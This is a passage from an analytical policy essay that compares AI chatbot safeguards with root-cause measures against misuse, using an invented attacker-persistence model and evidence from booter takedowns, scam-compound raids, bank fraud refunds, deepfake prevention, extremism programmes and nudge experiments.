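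The uplift model also leaves out rival tools. People who meet a safeguard keep trying the same assistant until they succeed or give up. This is unrealistic when a blocked user can turn to an open-weight model.

### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year set out to write a computer virus that could shut down a company. Each person succeeds if they keep working for the time needed and fails if they give up sooner. How long people are willing to work follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 weeks, so the same fraction of those still working gives up every week. The chance that someone is still working after *t* weeks is e^(−*t*/4).

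The work takes 16 weeks without AI, 8 with an unguarded assistant and 14 with a guarded one. Later, a rival company publishes an open-weight model that cuts the time to 10 weeks.

| Situation | Weeks needed | Successes from 100 attempts | Successes from 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 16 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Unguarded assistant | 8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| Guarded assistant | 14 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Guarded assistant and rival open model | 10 | 8.2 | 4.1 |

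Before the rival appears, the safeguard prevents 10.5 of the 11.7 successes that the unguarded assistant would have added. Halving the number of attempts would prevent fewer. But even a perfect safeguard could only bring the results back to the 16 weeks and 1.8 successes that would have occurred without the assistant. Reducing those takes resilience or fewer attempts.

With the rival model, attackers take the 10-week route and successes rise to 8.2. Without the safeguard, they would use the company's own assistant and succeed 13.5 times, so the safeguard now prevents 5.3 successes instead of 10.5. Halving the attempts without a safeguard would leave 6.8 successes, so that measure now ranks above the safeguard alone. Doing both would leave 4.1.

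The company could truthfully report that its guarded assistant adds no risk. With the rival available, attackers need 10 weeks whether or not the assistant exists, so *U* is zero. Yet there are more than four times as many successes as before anyone had AI. Uplift is a reasonable measure of one company's responsibility, but a government that wants to know how many attacks to expect needs the total.

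Resilience keeps more of its effect in this situation because it doesn't depend on which model the attacker uses. If companies' better defenses added 4 weeks to every route, the route using the rival model would take 14 weeks instead of 10, and successes would fall from 8.2 to 3.0.

### How quickly people give up

If people in the example gave up sooner, so that mean persistence fell from 4 weeks to 3, the rival model would yield 3.6 successes from 100 attempts, fewer than if half of the people had never started. This result depends on the assumption that persistence follows an exponential distribution, in which hardly anyone carries on for very long.

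Real attackers may persist much longer than the exponential pattern in the example implies. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated how long a lone attacker would persist, using past terrorist plots and a survey of experts and forecasters. As a check, he looked at how long ordinary people stick to diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships. He concluded that roughly half drop out each time the effort doubles. Of those who put in one month, about 32 percent would last three months, 16 percent six months and 8 percent a full year. Under the exponential pattern, fewer than one in 100,000 would last a year.

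With Righetti's slower dropout, raising the time needed from 8 weeks to 14 would cut successes by 43 percent instead of 78 percent. The AI would have only doubled the number of successes, instead of multiplying them by seven as in the example, so the safeguard would still remove most of what the AI had added. But a much larger share of the harm would have happened without any AI, and no AI safeguard can prevent that part. So the more persistent the offenders are, the stronger the case for resilience and for measures against the causes. Righetti's estimate is for would-be bioterrorists, and it would be worth collecting comparable figures for ordinary hackers or swindlers before applying it to them.

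### Who finds a substitute, and how soon

In the example, every attacker switched to the rival model as soon as it appeared. In practice, some people find a substitute quickly and others never do. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this variation. The paper is about whether a company should publish a powerful model's files or restrict access to it, but a refusal also withholds a capability, and the person refused can look for it elsewhere, such as by using a foreign model, buying resold access or stealing the files.

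Commey assumes that each group finds an adequate substitute at a constant rate, *λ* per year. The chance that a member of the group still lacks one after *t* years is

e^(−*λt*)

and the average wait is 1/*λ* years. His baseline rates are 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and 0.70 for defenders, such as small companies and volunteers who maintain free software. For opportunists, the rate is close to zero.

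| Group | Rate *λ* | Average wait | Still without a substitute after 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated adversaries | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 39% | 15% |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 25% |
| Opportunists | Near 0 | Very long | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

If all 100 attackers in the invented example found the rival model at the rate for sophisticated adversaries, the guarded assistant would start with 3.0 successes a year, rising to 6.2 for attackers who began a year later and 7.4 for those who began after two years. If all were opportunists, the number would stay near 3.0. On these assumptions, most of a safeguard's lasting benefit comes from its effect on the least committed attackers.

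In the same calculation, half of the defenders still lack the capability after a year of restriction, compared with 39 percent of the sophisticated adversaries. If the capability is equally useful to both, publishing the model at that point would add more to the defenders' expected capability than to the adversaries'. Hugging Face's security team was in the defenders' position when commercial models refused to analyse its attack log, although it had the hardware to run a substitute immediately.

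As Commey says, this does not mean that companies should publish their models or drop their safeguards. Publishing a model would give opportunists nearly the full benefit of a tool they would otherwise have gone without, and nobody can recall the files afterwards. Adversaries may also get more out of the same model than defenders do. In one of his examples, this reverses the result even though the adversaries find substitutes four times as fast.

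He also compared the net benefit of four policies: permanent restriction, early access for selected defenders followed by publication, immediate publication with safeguards, and immediate publication with almost no safeguards. With his baseline numbers, early access for defenders did slightly better than publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, publication with safeguards won most often, in 44 percent of cases, and permanent restriction won in 18 percent. Those percentages aren't probabilities, because they depend on which inputs he allowed. When he widened the input ranges, permanent restriction won in 32 percent of cases.

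Safeguards on a published model can be worthwhile even though skilled users can remove them. In Commey's baseline, they deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse but make defenders 13 percent less effective. These figures are also assumptions, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly predicts that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and its main concern is highly motivated users.

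Nobody has measured the substitution rates. A model's release date is a poor guide to them, because people must be able to run the model as well as download it. Moonshot advises using at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, so most small hospitals and most amateur hackers could not run it. Assuming a constant rate is also unrealistic, because a new open-weight model becomes available to everyone on the same day. The share of people without a substitute may therefore hold steady for months and then drop suddenly. The rate for opportunists could also rise as open models become easier to use.

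### Frequent harms and catastrophes

Multiplying the number of attempts by the damage each one does can make very different problems look the same. A hundred thousand frauds a year at $1,000 each cost $100 million. An attack that happens once in a thousand years and costs $100 billion also averages $100 million a year, but a government would have to tackle the two problems in different ways.

Frequent harms provide evidence about which measures work. If a bank's customers report 10,000 frauds a month and the reports are independent, chance alone would move the total by about 100 in a typical month. A measure that prevented 5 percent of the frauds would remove 500, enough to notice. Frauds actually come in waves, which makes the effect harder to detect, but the bank can still try a safeguard in one region, compare it with a police campaign in another and drop whichever prevents less fraud.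 Neither has to be perfect, because each prevented fraud is a gain even if others still occur.

The uplift model needs some adjustment for crimes like these, because it is based on whether a person has the patience to finish one long attempt, and a swindler makes many short ones. If a chatbot's refusals double the time he takes to write each message, and writing is what limits him, he sends half as many. If he can reuse one good message on thousands of people, the delay hardly matters. It is therefore better to compare how much the safeguard reduces the number of victims per swindler per month with how many swindlers a root-cause measure would remove.

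Very few people attempt catastrophic attacks. Righetti estimates that in any year, 0.3 in every million people with a doctorate in laboratory biology would make a serious attempt to cause an epidemic. He puts the figure at 0.03 per million for people with a first degree in science or engineering, and 0.01 per million for everyone else. He counts about 220 million people worldwide in these groups with enough money to try. If his rates held for all of them, two or three would begin an attempt each year, and most would fail.

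Finding those two or three in advance would be close to impossible. A screening test that flagged only one innocent person in a thousand would still flag 220,000 people. A programme against social isolation or extremism might reach some of the right people by reaching everyone, but nobody could tell from the number of attacks whether it had worked, so the case for it would have to rest on its other benefits. A safeguard, by contrast, can stop an attacker whom nobody has identified.

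The safeguard's success would be just as hard to observe. Righetti puts the chance of a lone attacker causing an epidemic at 0.15 percent a year, rising to 1.0 percent (with a range of 0.15 to 13 percent) if AI gave many more people the necessary skills and nobody took further precautions. Twenty years without such an epidemic would be 97 percent likely at the lower risk and 82 percent likely at 1.0 percent, so going that long without one would be only weak evidence that the safeguard had worked. Companies have to rely on red teams and expert judgement instead.

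The number of attempts may not be fixed here either. Righetti observes that someone who expects a year of work and a 1 percent chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months and a 20 percent chance. If so, a safeguard that everyone believed was strong would reduce attempts as well as successes, and the uplift model would understate its value.

Experts expect precautions to help. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity. Their median estimate for the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, but fell back to 0.4 percent if governments and companies also protected AI models against jailbreaks and made sellers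 of synthetic DNA check their customers and orders. The DNA checks would work whichever AI model a customer had used.

These are opinions about events that have never happened, and the same group underestimated how quickly AI would improve. Most of them thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but an OpenAI model did so within months. However, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing a randomised trial of how much AI helped people in a laboratory.

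The specialists' hopeful figure of 0.4 percent also depended on the leading AI models being closed. It therefore doesn't account for a rival open model like the one that removed most of the safeguard's benefit in the invented example. A safeguard that covers half of the available chatbots may still prevent some fraud losses, but a single capable model without safeguards could be enough for someone to start an epidemic.

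## Do measures against the underlying causes work?

In the invented example, halving the number of attempts prevented more attacks than the safeguard did once a rival model appeared. That comparison assumed that someone knows how to halve them. The best evidence on whether anyone does comes from one small area of hacking, where researchers can count attacks week by week. There is much less evidence on fraud, sexual deepfakes and violent extremism.

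### Police action against paid website attacks

A booter is a website that knocks other people offline for a fee, usually $10 to $20 a month. It uses denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with more internet traffic than the target can handle. Many customers are teenagers who want to beat an opponent in an online game or disrupt a school exam, and many wrongly believe this is legal. Customers need no technical skill, so they resemble the opportunistic misusers whom AI safeguards seem to hold back.

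Police have tried arrests, warnings and takedowns, in which they seize the booters' web addresses. In *Booting the Booters* (2019), Collier, Thomas and colleagues compared the results. They counted attacks through decoy servers that booters unknowingly used, and checked the counts against the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. They estimated how many attacks to expect each week between June 2016 and April 2019, based on the upward trend and the school holidays, then looked for periods when the actual number fell well short. They found five, each close to a widely reported event.

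| Event | Fall in attacks worldwide | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| A large hacking forum closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of the Mirai attack software, October 2018 | 40% | 8 weeks |
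| The FBI seizes 15 web addresses and arrests three operators, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |

Some of the matches could be coincidences, because the researchers found the dips first and matched them to the news afterwards. Collier and colleagues don't credit the 40 percent fall to the sentence alone, since other events were disrupting the market in the same weeks and several other well-publicised sentences produced no dip. They have more confidence in the broad actions that made booters hard to find. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019), an independent study, also found only a temporary fall after the December 2018 takedown. Enforcement can also backfire. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently in revenge against the Dutch police.

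A takedown works much like an AI safeguard, since it closes one route to an attack without reducing demand. Britain's National Crime Agency tried to reduce demand. From late December 2017 to June 2018, it bought Google adverts that appeared when someone in Britain searched for a booter, warning that booter attacks are illegal. Before the campaign, attacks were growing in both Britain and America, with trends of 3.2 and 5.3 on the researchers' scale. During it, the American trend rose to 6.8 while the British one fell to −0.1, or roughly flat. Attacks on British targets began to grow again after August. Collier and colleagues think the adverts deterred new users by undermining the belief that booting is harmless and more or less legal.

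The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, so they would be very good value if they caused all of this. But *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks* (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023) evaluated seven later campaigns in six European countries and found mixed results. It compared attacks on each country with attacks on similar countries without adverts. Five campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 percent during the one in Portugal and rose by 30 percent during one in the Netherlands. Each comparison involved only four or five countries, so the margins of error are themselves uncertain.

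One likely reason for the difference is that British officers also visited young people at home during the original campaign. A warning from a police officer at the door, with parents listening, may deter them more than an advert above search results. The adverts may also have worked better than the later studies could detect, since people abroad launch many of the attacks on any one country. The British result is promising, but it covers only one country over about half a year.

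### A bigger takedown, and a shorter effect

In December 2022 the FBI and its partners seized the addresses of the 48 largest booters, about half of those operating. They seized 13 more addresses in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (*Assessing the Aftermath*, 2025) hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could watch customers arrive, find the booter gone and try another.

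Twenty-five of the 48 booters came back, typically within a day, but their new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent for about six weeks and then recovered as new booters opened. Those figures may overstate the effect, because attacks often drop around Christmas. The second takedown made almost no difference, and all 11 booters it hit returned, typically within two days.

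Attitudes changed more slowly. Five years earlier, members of a large hacking forum had focused on how little British police could do. By 2023 some were discussing the risk of arrest, and hardly anyone still claimed that booting was legal. Vu and colleagues attribute this to the cumulative effect of police work, which is plausible, although interest in booters was fading on the forum anyway.

Targeting booters' income is closer to treating a cause. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that after PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11 percent of the vDOS customers who had paid through PayPal switched to Bitcoin. Even so, vDOS probably stayed profitable until the police arrested its operators.

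Police are still using all of these methods. In April 2026 the U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* announced the seizure of eight more addresses and a new round of search adverts. American authorities had by then seized over 100 addresses in four years, but the department acknowledged that booters had "continued to proliferate". The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026) describes an operation in which Europol, the EU's police agency, also shifted towards prevention. Europol obtained details of more than three million accounts from seized databases.

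Some companies that develop AI already help with operations to seize websites, though they can't seize the sites themselves. Google and Amazon's cloud business assisted the American operation, as did PayPal and several firms that route internet traffic.

### Why scam compounds survive raids

The syndicates that run South-East Asia's scam compounds have far more money and protection than a teenager with a booter. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN's human rights office (OHCHR), cites an estimate of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. It draws partly on interviews with 19 survivors, which can't establish how common each abuse is, but it describes three conditions that keep the business going.

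The first is forced labour. Recruiters promise ordinary jobs, and managers then confiscate passports, invent debts and beat people who miss their targets. One Thai survivor had to bring in $9,500 a day. Families have received ransom demands of up to $100,000. Recruiters can quickly replace anyone who leaves, so rescuing people helps them but may not reduce the number of scams.

Officials also protect the compounds. Survivors described police officers collecting payments from managers and immigration staff guiding new arrivals past the usual checks. Operators often learned of raids in advance and moved or hid their workers. OHCHR quotes the UN's drugs and crime office, UNODC, as saying that large compounds "could not exist without some official complicity".

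The third condition is that the money is easy to launder. Syndicates move it through bank accounts they open or take over in other people's names (mule accounts), then through cryptocurrency and private brokers, and back into ordinary banks. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia's Interconnected Criminal Economy* (Koroleva, 2026) reports that fraud syndicates share laundering services with drug traffickers and illegal casinos, an arrangement a UNODC official compared to franchising. Because these services are shared, closing one compound does not stop them.

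Governments have acted against all three. In February 2025 about 7,000 people left compounds on the border between Thailand and Myanmar in just over two weeks. Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet access to compounds across the border, but the operators reportedly turned to satellite internet. Observers told OHCHR that compounds often reopen or move soon after a raid. In a UNODC statement carried by Prachatai English, an official named Hofmann said the roots "simply migrate". JURIST's *UN report exposes explosive growth of Southeast Asian crime syndicates* (2026) describes syndicates moving into smaller premises in two Cambodian cities after raids elsewhere.

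So measures other than technical fixes can also displace a problem. Raids cause compounds to move, much as a refusal sends a user to another chatbot. Some attempts to prevent trafficking have had a similar result. OHCHR found that traffickers switched to more dangerous routes when countries made tourist visas harder to get.

The scam industry's largest financial loss to enforcement came in October 2025, when the United States seized 127,000 bitcoins, worth $14 billion, in a case against the head of Cambodia's Prince Group. Cambodia later arrested and deported him. The seized amount equals only about four months of the industry's earnings in the Mekong region, by one estimate. Scams cost people in East and South-East Asia, Australia and New Zealand as much as $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the UNODC estimate that Koroleva reports. Nobody knows how much enforcement reduced these losses,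 because nobody knows what they would have been without it.

An AI company can close a compound's accounts and pass evidence to the police. Further action depends on governments, including some whose officials take a share of the profits.

### Making banks pay

Governments can also change who bears the loss from fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000 per case. The victim's bank and the bank that received the money each pay half. Banks used to lose little when criminals received money through mule accounts they had opened there, so the rule gives banks a reason to check their own customers more carefully.

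The rule works as compensation. In its first months, banks returned well over four-fifths of the money lost in eligible cases. It also took effect quickly for an institutional reform, about 15 months after Parliament passed the law behind it, although a voluntary code had prepared the way since 2019.

The refund rule's effect on fraud is less clear. According to the trade body UK Finance, losses to this kind of scam fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, so most of the improvement came before the rule. In the first half of 2025, the number of cases was 8 percent lower than a year earlier, but losses were 12 percent higher. Australia had no such rule, and the losses Australians reported still fell by about a third between 2022 and 2024. In 2023 it set up a national centre where banks, phone companies and police share information about scams. Comparing the two countries is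 not a controlled experiment, but it gives no reason to credit refunds with a large fall in fraud.

The fall in cases has so far given little support to critics' fear that customers would become careless if they knew they would be reimbursed. AI developers can't introduce such a rule, but a legislature could make them share the cost of scams as well.

### Why people make sexual deepfakes

People who make sexual deepfakes often seem to have weaker and shorter-lived motives than the managers of a scam compound. In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024), Rebecca Umbach and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, and 1.8 percent admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share such images. The true figure is probably higher, since respondents had to confess to something shameful and often illegal.

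Asher Flynn and colleagues interviewed ten perpetrators and fifteen victims in Australia for *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse* (2025). Some perpetrators were curious about the technology or wanted to impress male friends, while others wanted to hurt or control someone. The perpetrators tended to play down the harm. The child-protection organisation Thorn surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and about 2 percent said they had made a fake nude of somebody else. Most of these respondents had found the tools through app stores, search engines or social media. They number only about two dozen, but their answers fit Felson and Clarke's view that an easy opportunity can turn someone into an offender.

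School lessons on deepfakes are too new for there to be much evidence on whether they work, so the nearest evidence comes from programmes against sexual harassment. Bruce Taylor and colleagues ran a randomised trial of one such programme, Shifting Boundaries, in 30 New York middle schools. Some schools taught pupils about the law and about respecting others. Others asked pupils to mark on maps where they felt unsafe, had teachers patrol those places, and let staff impose a kind of school restraining order. Some schools did both and some did neither. Six months later, the building-based measures had reduced several kinds of sexual harassment and violence by roughly a quarter to a half, while the lessons alone had made no clear difference.

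A review of school programmes on dating violence by Lisa De La Rue and colleagues found that they improved what teenagers knew and believed about it, with little sign that they changed behaviour. Together with the success of supervision in school corridors, this casts doubt on the assumption that education treats the cause and supervision only the symptom. But supervision may not work against an app, because schools can't watch pupils at home.

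The effect of criminal law is even less certain. Umbach and colleagues found people who admitted to making or sharing such images even in countries with specific laws against it. South Korea made it a crime to possess or watch sexual deepfakes in September 2024. Police recorded about 1,200 deepfake sex crimes that year, up from 180 the year before, and about four-fifths of the people they arrested were teenagers. A national scandal that summer led many more victims to come forward, so the increase doesn't show that the law failed.

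Warnings at the moment of temptation have done better in tests. Moneva and Leukfeldt cite an experiment in which some warning banners halved visits to a pornography site that advertised "barely legal" performers. In Britain, Pornhub tested a warning and a chatbot offering confidential help, which appeared when a search suggested an interest in child abuse. Researchers at the University of Tasmania found that such searches declined over the 18-month trial, and that in 82 percent of the sessions with a warning, the person did not search for such material again. The trial had no comparison group, and some people may have gone to another site. The chatbot appeared about 2.8 million times but led to fewer than 1,700 requests for information about the helpline, so any benefit came mostly from the warning.

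Therapy can affect the motive itself. In a Swedish-led trial with 160 people who viewed child abuse images, most of them recruited on the dark web, an eight-week online course reduced viewing time more than a placebo course did. The effect was modest and self-reported, but the evidence is still stronger than it is for most measures against the causes of AI misuse.

An AI developer could adopt the warnings almost immediately. When an image generator refuses to undress a classmate, it could add that making the picture may be a crime and would hurt her badly. To test whether this helps, the company could show the warning to a random half of the users it refuses and count how many in each half try again. The count would miss users who switched to another app.

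### Turning people away from violence

Many countries run programmes to prevent people from joining violent movements or to help them leave. These programmes may offer a mentor, religious or political discussion, therapy, or help finding work. Few have been rigorously evaluated, and most published studies describe how a programme operated or whether participants liked it.

One of the better studies comes from Sri Lanka, which put more than 11,000 former Tamil Tigers through rehabilitation after defeating the separatist group in 2009. David Webber and colleagues compared detainees who received the full programme with others who received little of it. After a year, those in the full programme expressed less extreme views. But detainees who wanted to go home had an obvious reason to express moderate views, and their side had just lost the war. The researchers also found fairly moderate views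 among people who had already gone home, which makes pretence less likely.

A better test is difficult because terrorism is rare. Thomas Renard examined 557 people whom Belgian courts had convicted of jihadist offences since 1990 and found that fewer than 5 percent had gone back to terrorism. If the usual rate were 3 percent and a programme halved it, a trial would need about 1,500 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is several times as many people as Belgium convicted in three decades. At that usual rate, even a programme that changed nobody could report that 97 percent of its graduates never reoffended.

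Single failures are just as hard to interpret. Usman Khan, who killed two people near London Bridge in 2019, had taken part in two British programmes for terrorist offenders. His attack showed that people who take part in such programmes can still kill, but one case can't show whether the programmes reduce the risk on average.

Researchers have much better evidence on ordinary violence. Christopher Blattman, Julian Jamison and Margaret Sheridan recruited 999 young men in Monrovia, Liberia, many of whom lived by theft or drug dealing, and randomly assigned them to eight weeks of group therapy, a $200 grant, both or neither. The therapy taught the men to control their impulses and to think of themselves as ordinary members of society. Ten years later, those who had received both were committing about half as much crime and violence as those who had received neither. This is a large and lasting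 effect on willingness to offend, but the men were poor street offenders who mostly acted alone or in small groups. Nobody knows whether therapy and cash would work on a committed extremist or a well-paid hacker.

AI developers could contribute directly to one part of this work. Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, about a conspiracy theory they believed. The model answered each person's arguments with evidence. Belief fell by about 20 percent on average and was still lower two months later. However, most conspiracy theorists never hurt anyone. A review by Sarah Carthy and colleagues of older attempts to counter extremist messages found small effects on some attitudes but no evidence that they reduced willingness to use violence. Most programmes also include mentoring, housing and supervision, which need local people whom the participant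 comes to trust.

### Unknown causes and harmful programmes

| Measure | Best evidence of its effect | Time | Who must act | What an AI developer could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booter takedowns | 20–40% fewer attacks at best | Lasts about 3 to 10 weeks | Police, internet companies | Share evidence |
| Warning adverts | Growth stopped in Britain; mostly no clear effect elsewhere | Lasts little longer than the adverts | Police, search engines | Show similar warnings |
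| Raids on scam compounds | Unknown; many reopen or move | Often undone soon afterwards | Several governments | Close accounts, report suspects |
| Bank refunds | Most eligible losses repaid; effect on fraud unclear | Over a year to introduce | Legislators, regulators, banks | Nothing comparable alone |
| School supervision | A quarter to a half less harassment and sexual violence | Seen after 6 months | Schools | Nothing |
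| Extremism programmes | Less extreme views in Sri Lanka; effect on violence unknown | A year or more | Prisons, police, social workers | Refer users to help |
| Therapy with cash | About half as much crime | 8 weeks to deliver; lasts 10 years | Governments, charities | Fund it |

Much of this record supports scepticism about root-cause measures. The causes are often uncertain. Poverty and poor schooling, which people commonly blame for extremism, predict it only weakly, and most people with any given risk factor never become violent. Even where the cause is well known, as with official protection of scam compounds, the people who could remove it may profit from it. A company that delayed filtering its chatbot until Myanmar had an honest police force would leave it unfiltered for a very long time.

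Some programmes also do harm. From the 1970s, popular American schemes known as Scared Straight took teenagers into prisons to hear from inmates how awful life there was. Anthony Petrosino and colleagues reviewed nine randomised trials and found that the visits made teenagers more likely to offend. An AI company's warnings could conceivably backfire too, by telling curious users that a forbidden thing is possible, which is another reason to test the warnings.

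But the evidence that safeguards prevent harm is no stronger. Anthropic's tests measured how hard its filter was to break, and the AI Security Institute's measured how useful chatbots' answers were to a fraudster. Neither measured how many attacks or frauds the safeguards stopped. Takedowns look weak partly because researchers counted actual attacks and saw them return after six weeks. A similar count for a chatbot's refusals might be equally disappointing.

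The comparison also depends on how long researchers look for results. A takedown affects the weekly figures at once, while less corrupt policing or a change in what teenagers think is acceptable might take a decade to show an effect, by which time many other things have changed. Governments could learn more by introducing such measures in different places at different times, as Swiss cities happened to do with drug consumption rooms. If one police region began home visits to young hackers a year before another, researchers could compare the two.

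## Do safeguards hide the problem or take the place of reform?

Critics doubt that safeguards prevent much harm, and they suspect that safeguards also cause some. Safeguards may push misuse out of sight. They may take the place of reform, because people lose interest in a problem's causes once they think a company has dealt with it. They may also shift blame to users when the developer's product encourages the harm. The evidence is much stronger for some of these charges than for others.

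### How a better refusal rate can hide more harm

Suppose a company's chatbot receives 1,000 requests a month for help with fraud and refuses 800 of them. After new training it refuses 95 percent, and 400 of the requests move to an open-weight model that refuses nothing. The chatbot now answers 30 of the 600 requests it still receives. The company records a fall in harmful answers from 200 a month to 30, but swindlers get 430 from the two models combined, more than twice as many as before.

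These numbers are invented, and the result depends on how many people leave and how useful the substitute is. If fewer than about 158 of the 1,000 requests had moved, the training would have reduced the total. If an answer from the open model were only half as useful to a swindler, the 400 would count as 200, and the total would be slightly above where it started.

The refusal rate may also improve when swindlers learn to pose as charities, because their requests are then no longer counted as harmful. Tests that use a fixed list of harmful requests have a related weakness, since developers can train a model until it refuses everything on the list.

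In child protection, signs of harm have shrunk for reasons unrelated to the harm itself. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects reports of abuse material from American online services, received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024. Part of the drop came from a new practice of bundling reports about the same viral image. The 2024 reports covered 29.2 million separate incidents. The centre also pointed to end-to-end encryption, which stops a service from reading its users' messages and had just become standard on Meta's Messenger.

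Report counts can also make misuse look more common than it is. Reports connected with AI passed a million in 2025, mostly because Amazon searched material it had gathered for training its models and reported what it found.

### What a guarded service can see

Defenders of safeguards reply that a guarded service lets its operator, and sometimes the police, see attempts at misuse. Someone who asks ChatGPT for illegal help leaves behind a conversation, an account and often a payment card, while outsiders can't see what he asks a model on his own laptop. OpenAI only learned that the covert campaign against a Japanese politician had gone ahead because the user it had refused came back to the same account.

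American law requires online services to report the images of child abuse they discover, so the authorities routinely learn what AI companies find. OpenAI sent 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the same months of 2024. ChatGPT had many more users by then and more ways to upload pictures, so the increase doesn't measure how much abuse grew. But each report gives investigators a possible lead, which they would not get from an open-weight model. Companies have no equivalent duty to report fraud.

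The reply overstates the role of refusals, though. A company sees what its users are doing because it stores conversations and has people review them, and it could monitor users just as closely while answering every request. A refusal may even reduce what the company sees, if the user leaves for a model that nobody monitors.

Detecting an attempt also does little good unless somebody acts on it. In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged a user in British Columbia for conversations about gun violence. Staff discussed telling the police, decided that the conversations didn't show a credible and imminent threat, and closed the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI then found that the user had opened a second account after the ban, and it changed its rules on when to contact the police. The decision looks worse in hindsight than it may have looked at the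 time, since a company that reported every violent conversation would overwhelm the police with reports about novelists and gamers. But closing the account didn't keep the user off the service or lead anyone to check on them.

Nobody can say how often safeguards hide the problem without knowing how many blocked users leave. A company could make this easier to detect by publishing the number of harmful requests it receives and the share it refuses, so that outsiders could compare the trend with banks' fraud losses.

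### A painless remedy and a carbon tax

Researchers have tested crowding out more directly, though mostly in climate policy. *The i-frame and the s-frame* (Chater and Loewenstein, 2023) draws on six experiments that Loewenstein published in 2019 with David Hagmann and Emily Ho. The experiments paired a carbon tax of $40 a ton with a nudge, a small change in how people encounter a choice, without limiting their options. This nudge would sign households up for renewable electricity unless they opted out.

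Participants imagined they were policymakers. In the first three experiments, some could adopt the tax or do nothing, while others could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. In the later experiments, participants were asked about both policies but differed in which one they decided on first.

| People compared | Nudge | Support for the tax without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
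|---|---|---|---|
| 201 online volunteers | Green electricity | 70% | 55% |
| 401 online volunteers | Green electricity | 72% | 63% |
| 399 online volunteers, told more about the tax's cost | Green electricity | 46% | 38% |
| 402 online volunteers, told more about the tax's cost | Green electricity | 45% | 26% |
| 400 online volunteers, told more about the tax's cost | Workplace pension | 44% | 44% |
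| 409 online volunteers | Green electricity | 61% | 43% |
| 321 graduates of a public policy school | Green electricity | 76% | 59% |
| 379 online volunteers | Green electricity | 70% | 60% |

Support for the tax fell in all seven comparisons that involved the green electricity nudge. Three of the falls were small enough that chance alone could explain them, but all seven together leave little doubt that the effect exists in surveys. People gave up on the tax when the nudge addressed the same problem. Reluctance to adopt two policies at once doesn't explain this, because the pension nudge made no difference. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

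Participants were less likely to adopt the tax when the nudge was available, partly because they rated the nudge at least as effective, although the tax would cut emissions far more. They seem to have welcomed the hope of a solution that cost them nothing. But the nudge also reduced adoption of the tax among people who knew that the tax would work better.

In the last experiment, two kinds of information removed the effect. When the researchers explained that the nudge would make only a small difference to total emissions, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent of those who had considered the nudge first without this explanation. When they instead pointed out that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes, support was 73 percent. Support for the nudge stayed at around 80 percent throughout, so explaining its limits did not measurably reduce support for it.

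All the decisions were hypothetical, and the researchers acknowledged that they couldn't tell whether the effect would hold in real lawmaking. A person who answers a five-minute survey for 50 cents also has less reason to think about a tax than someone who will pay it.

### Do companies prefer remedies aimed at individuals?

Chater and Loewenstein use the experiments in a larger argument. They distinguish the "i-frame", which attributes a problem to individual behaviour, from the "s-frame", which attributes it to the rules and institutions people live under. Both had spent much of their careers on i-frame remedies and came to regard this as a mistake, partly because the remedies had such small effects. An analysis of 126 trials run by two American government nudge units found an average effect of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 8.7 in trials published in academic journals, mainly because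 journals are more likely to publish striking results.

Their other reason was that companies opposed to regulation were promoting the same focus on individual behaviour. In the early 2000s the oil company BP promoted the idea of a personal carbon footprint and offered a calculator, which nearly 300,000 people completed in 2004. Food companies have stressed exercise and willpower, and financial firms have stressed personal saving. In each case, Chater and Loewenstein argue, the industry encouraged people to change their own habits while it lobbied against taxes and regulations that would have cost it money. Behavioural scientists unintentionally helped by designing better ways to change habits.

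They also argue that a preference for randomised trials tilts policy towards remedies for individuals, because researchers can randomly assign people to different letters or reminders but can rarely assign half a country to a different law. An AI company can likewise test two versions of a refusal on a million users within days, but nobody can test a police reform that way. Better evidence for safeguards could therefore partly reflect how easy they are to study.

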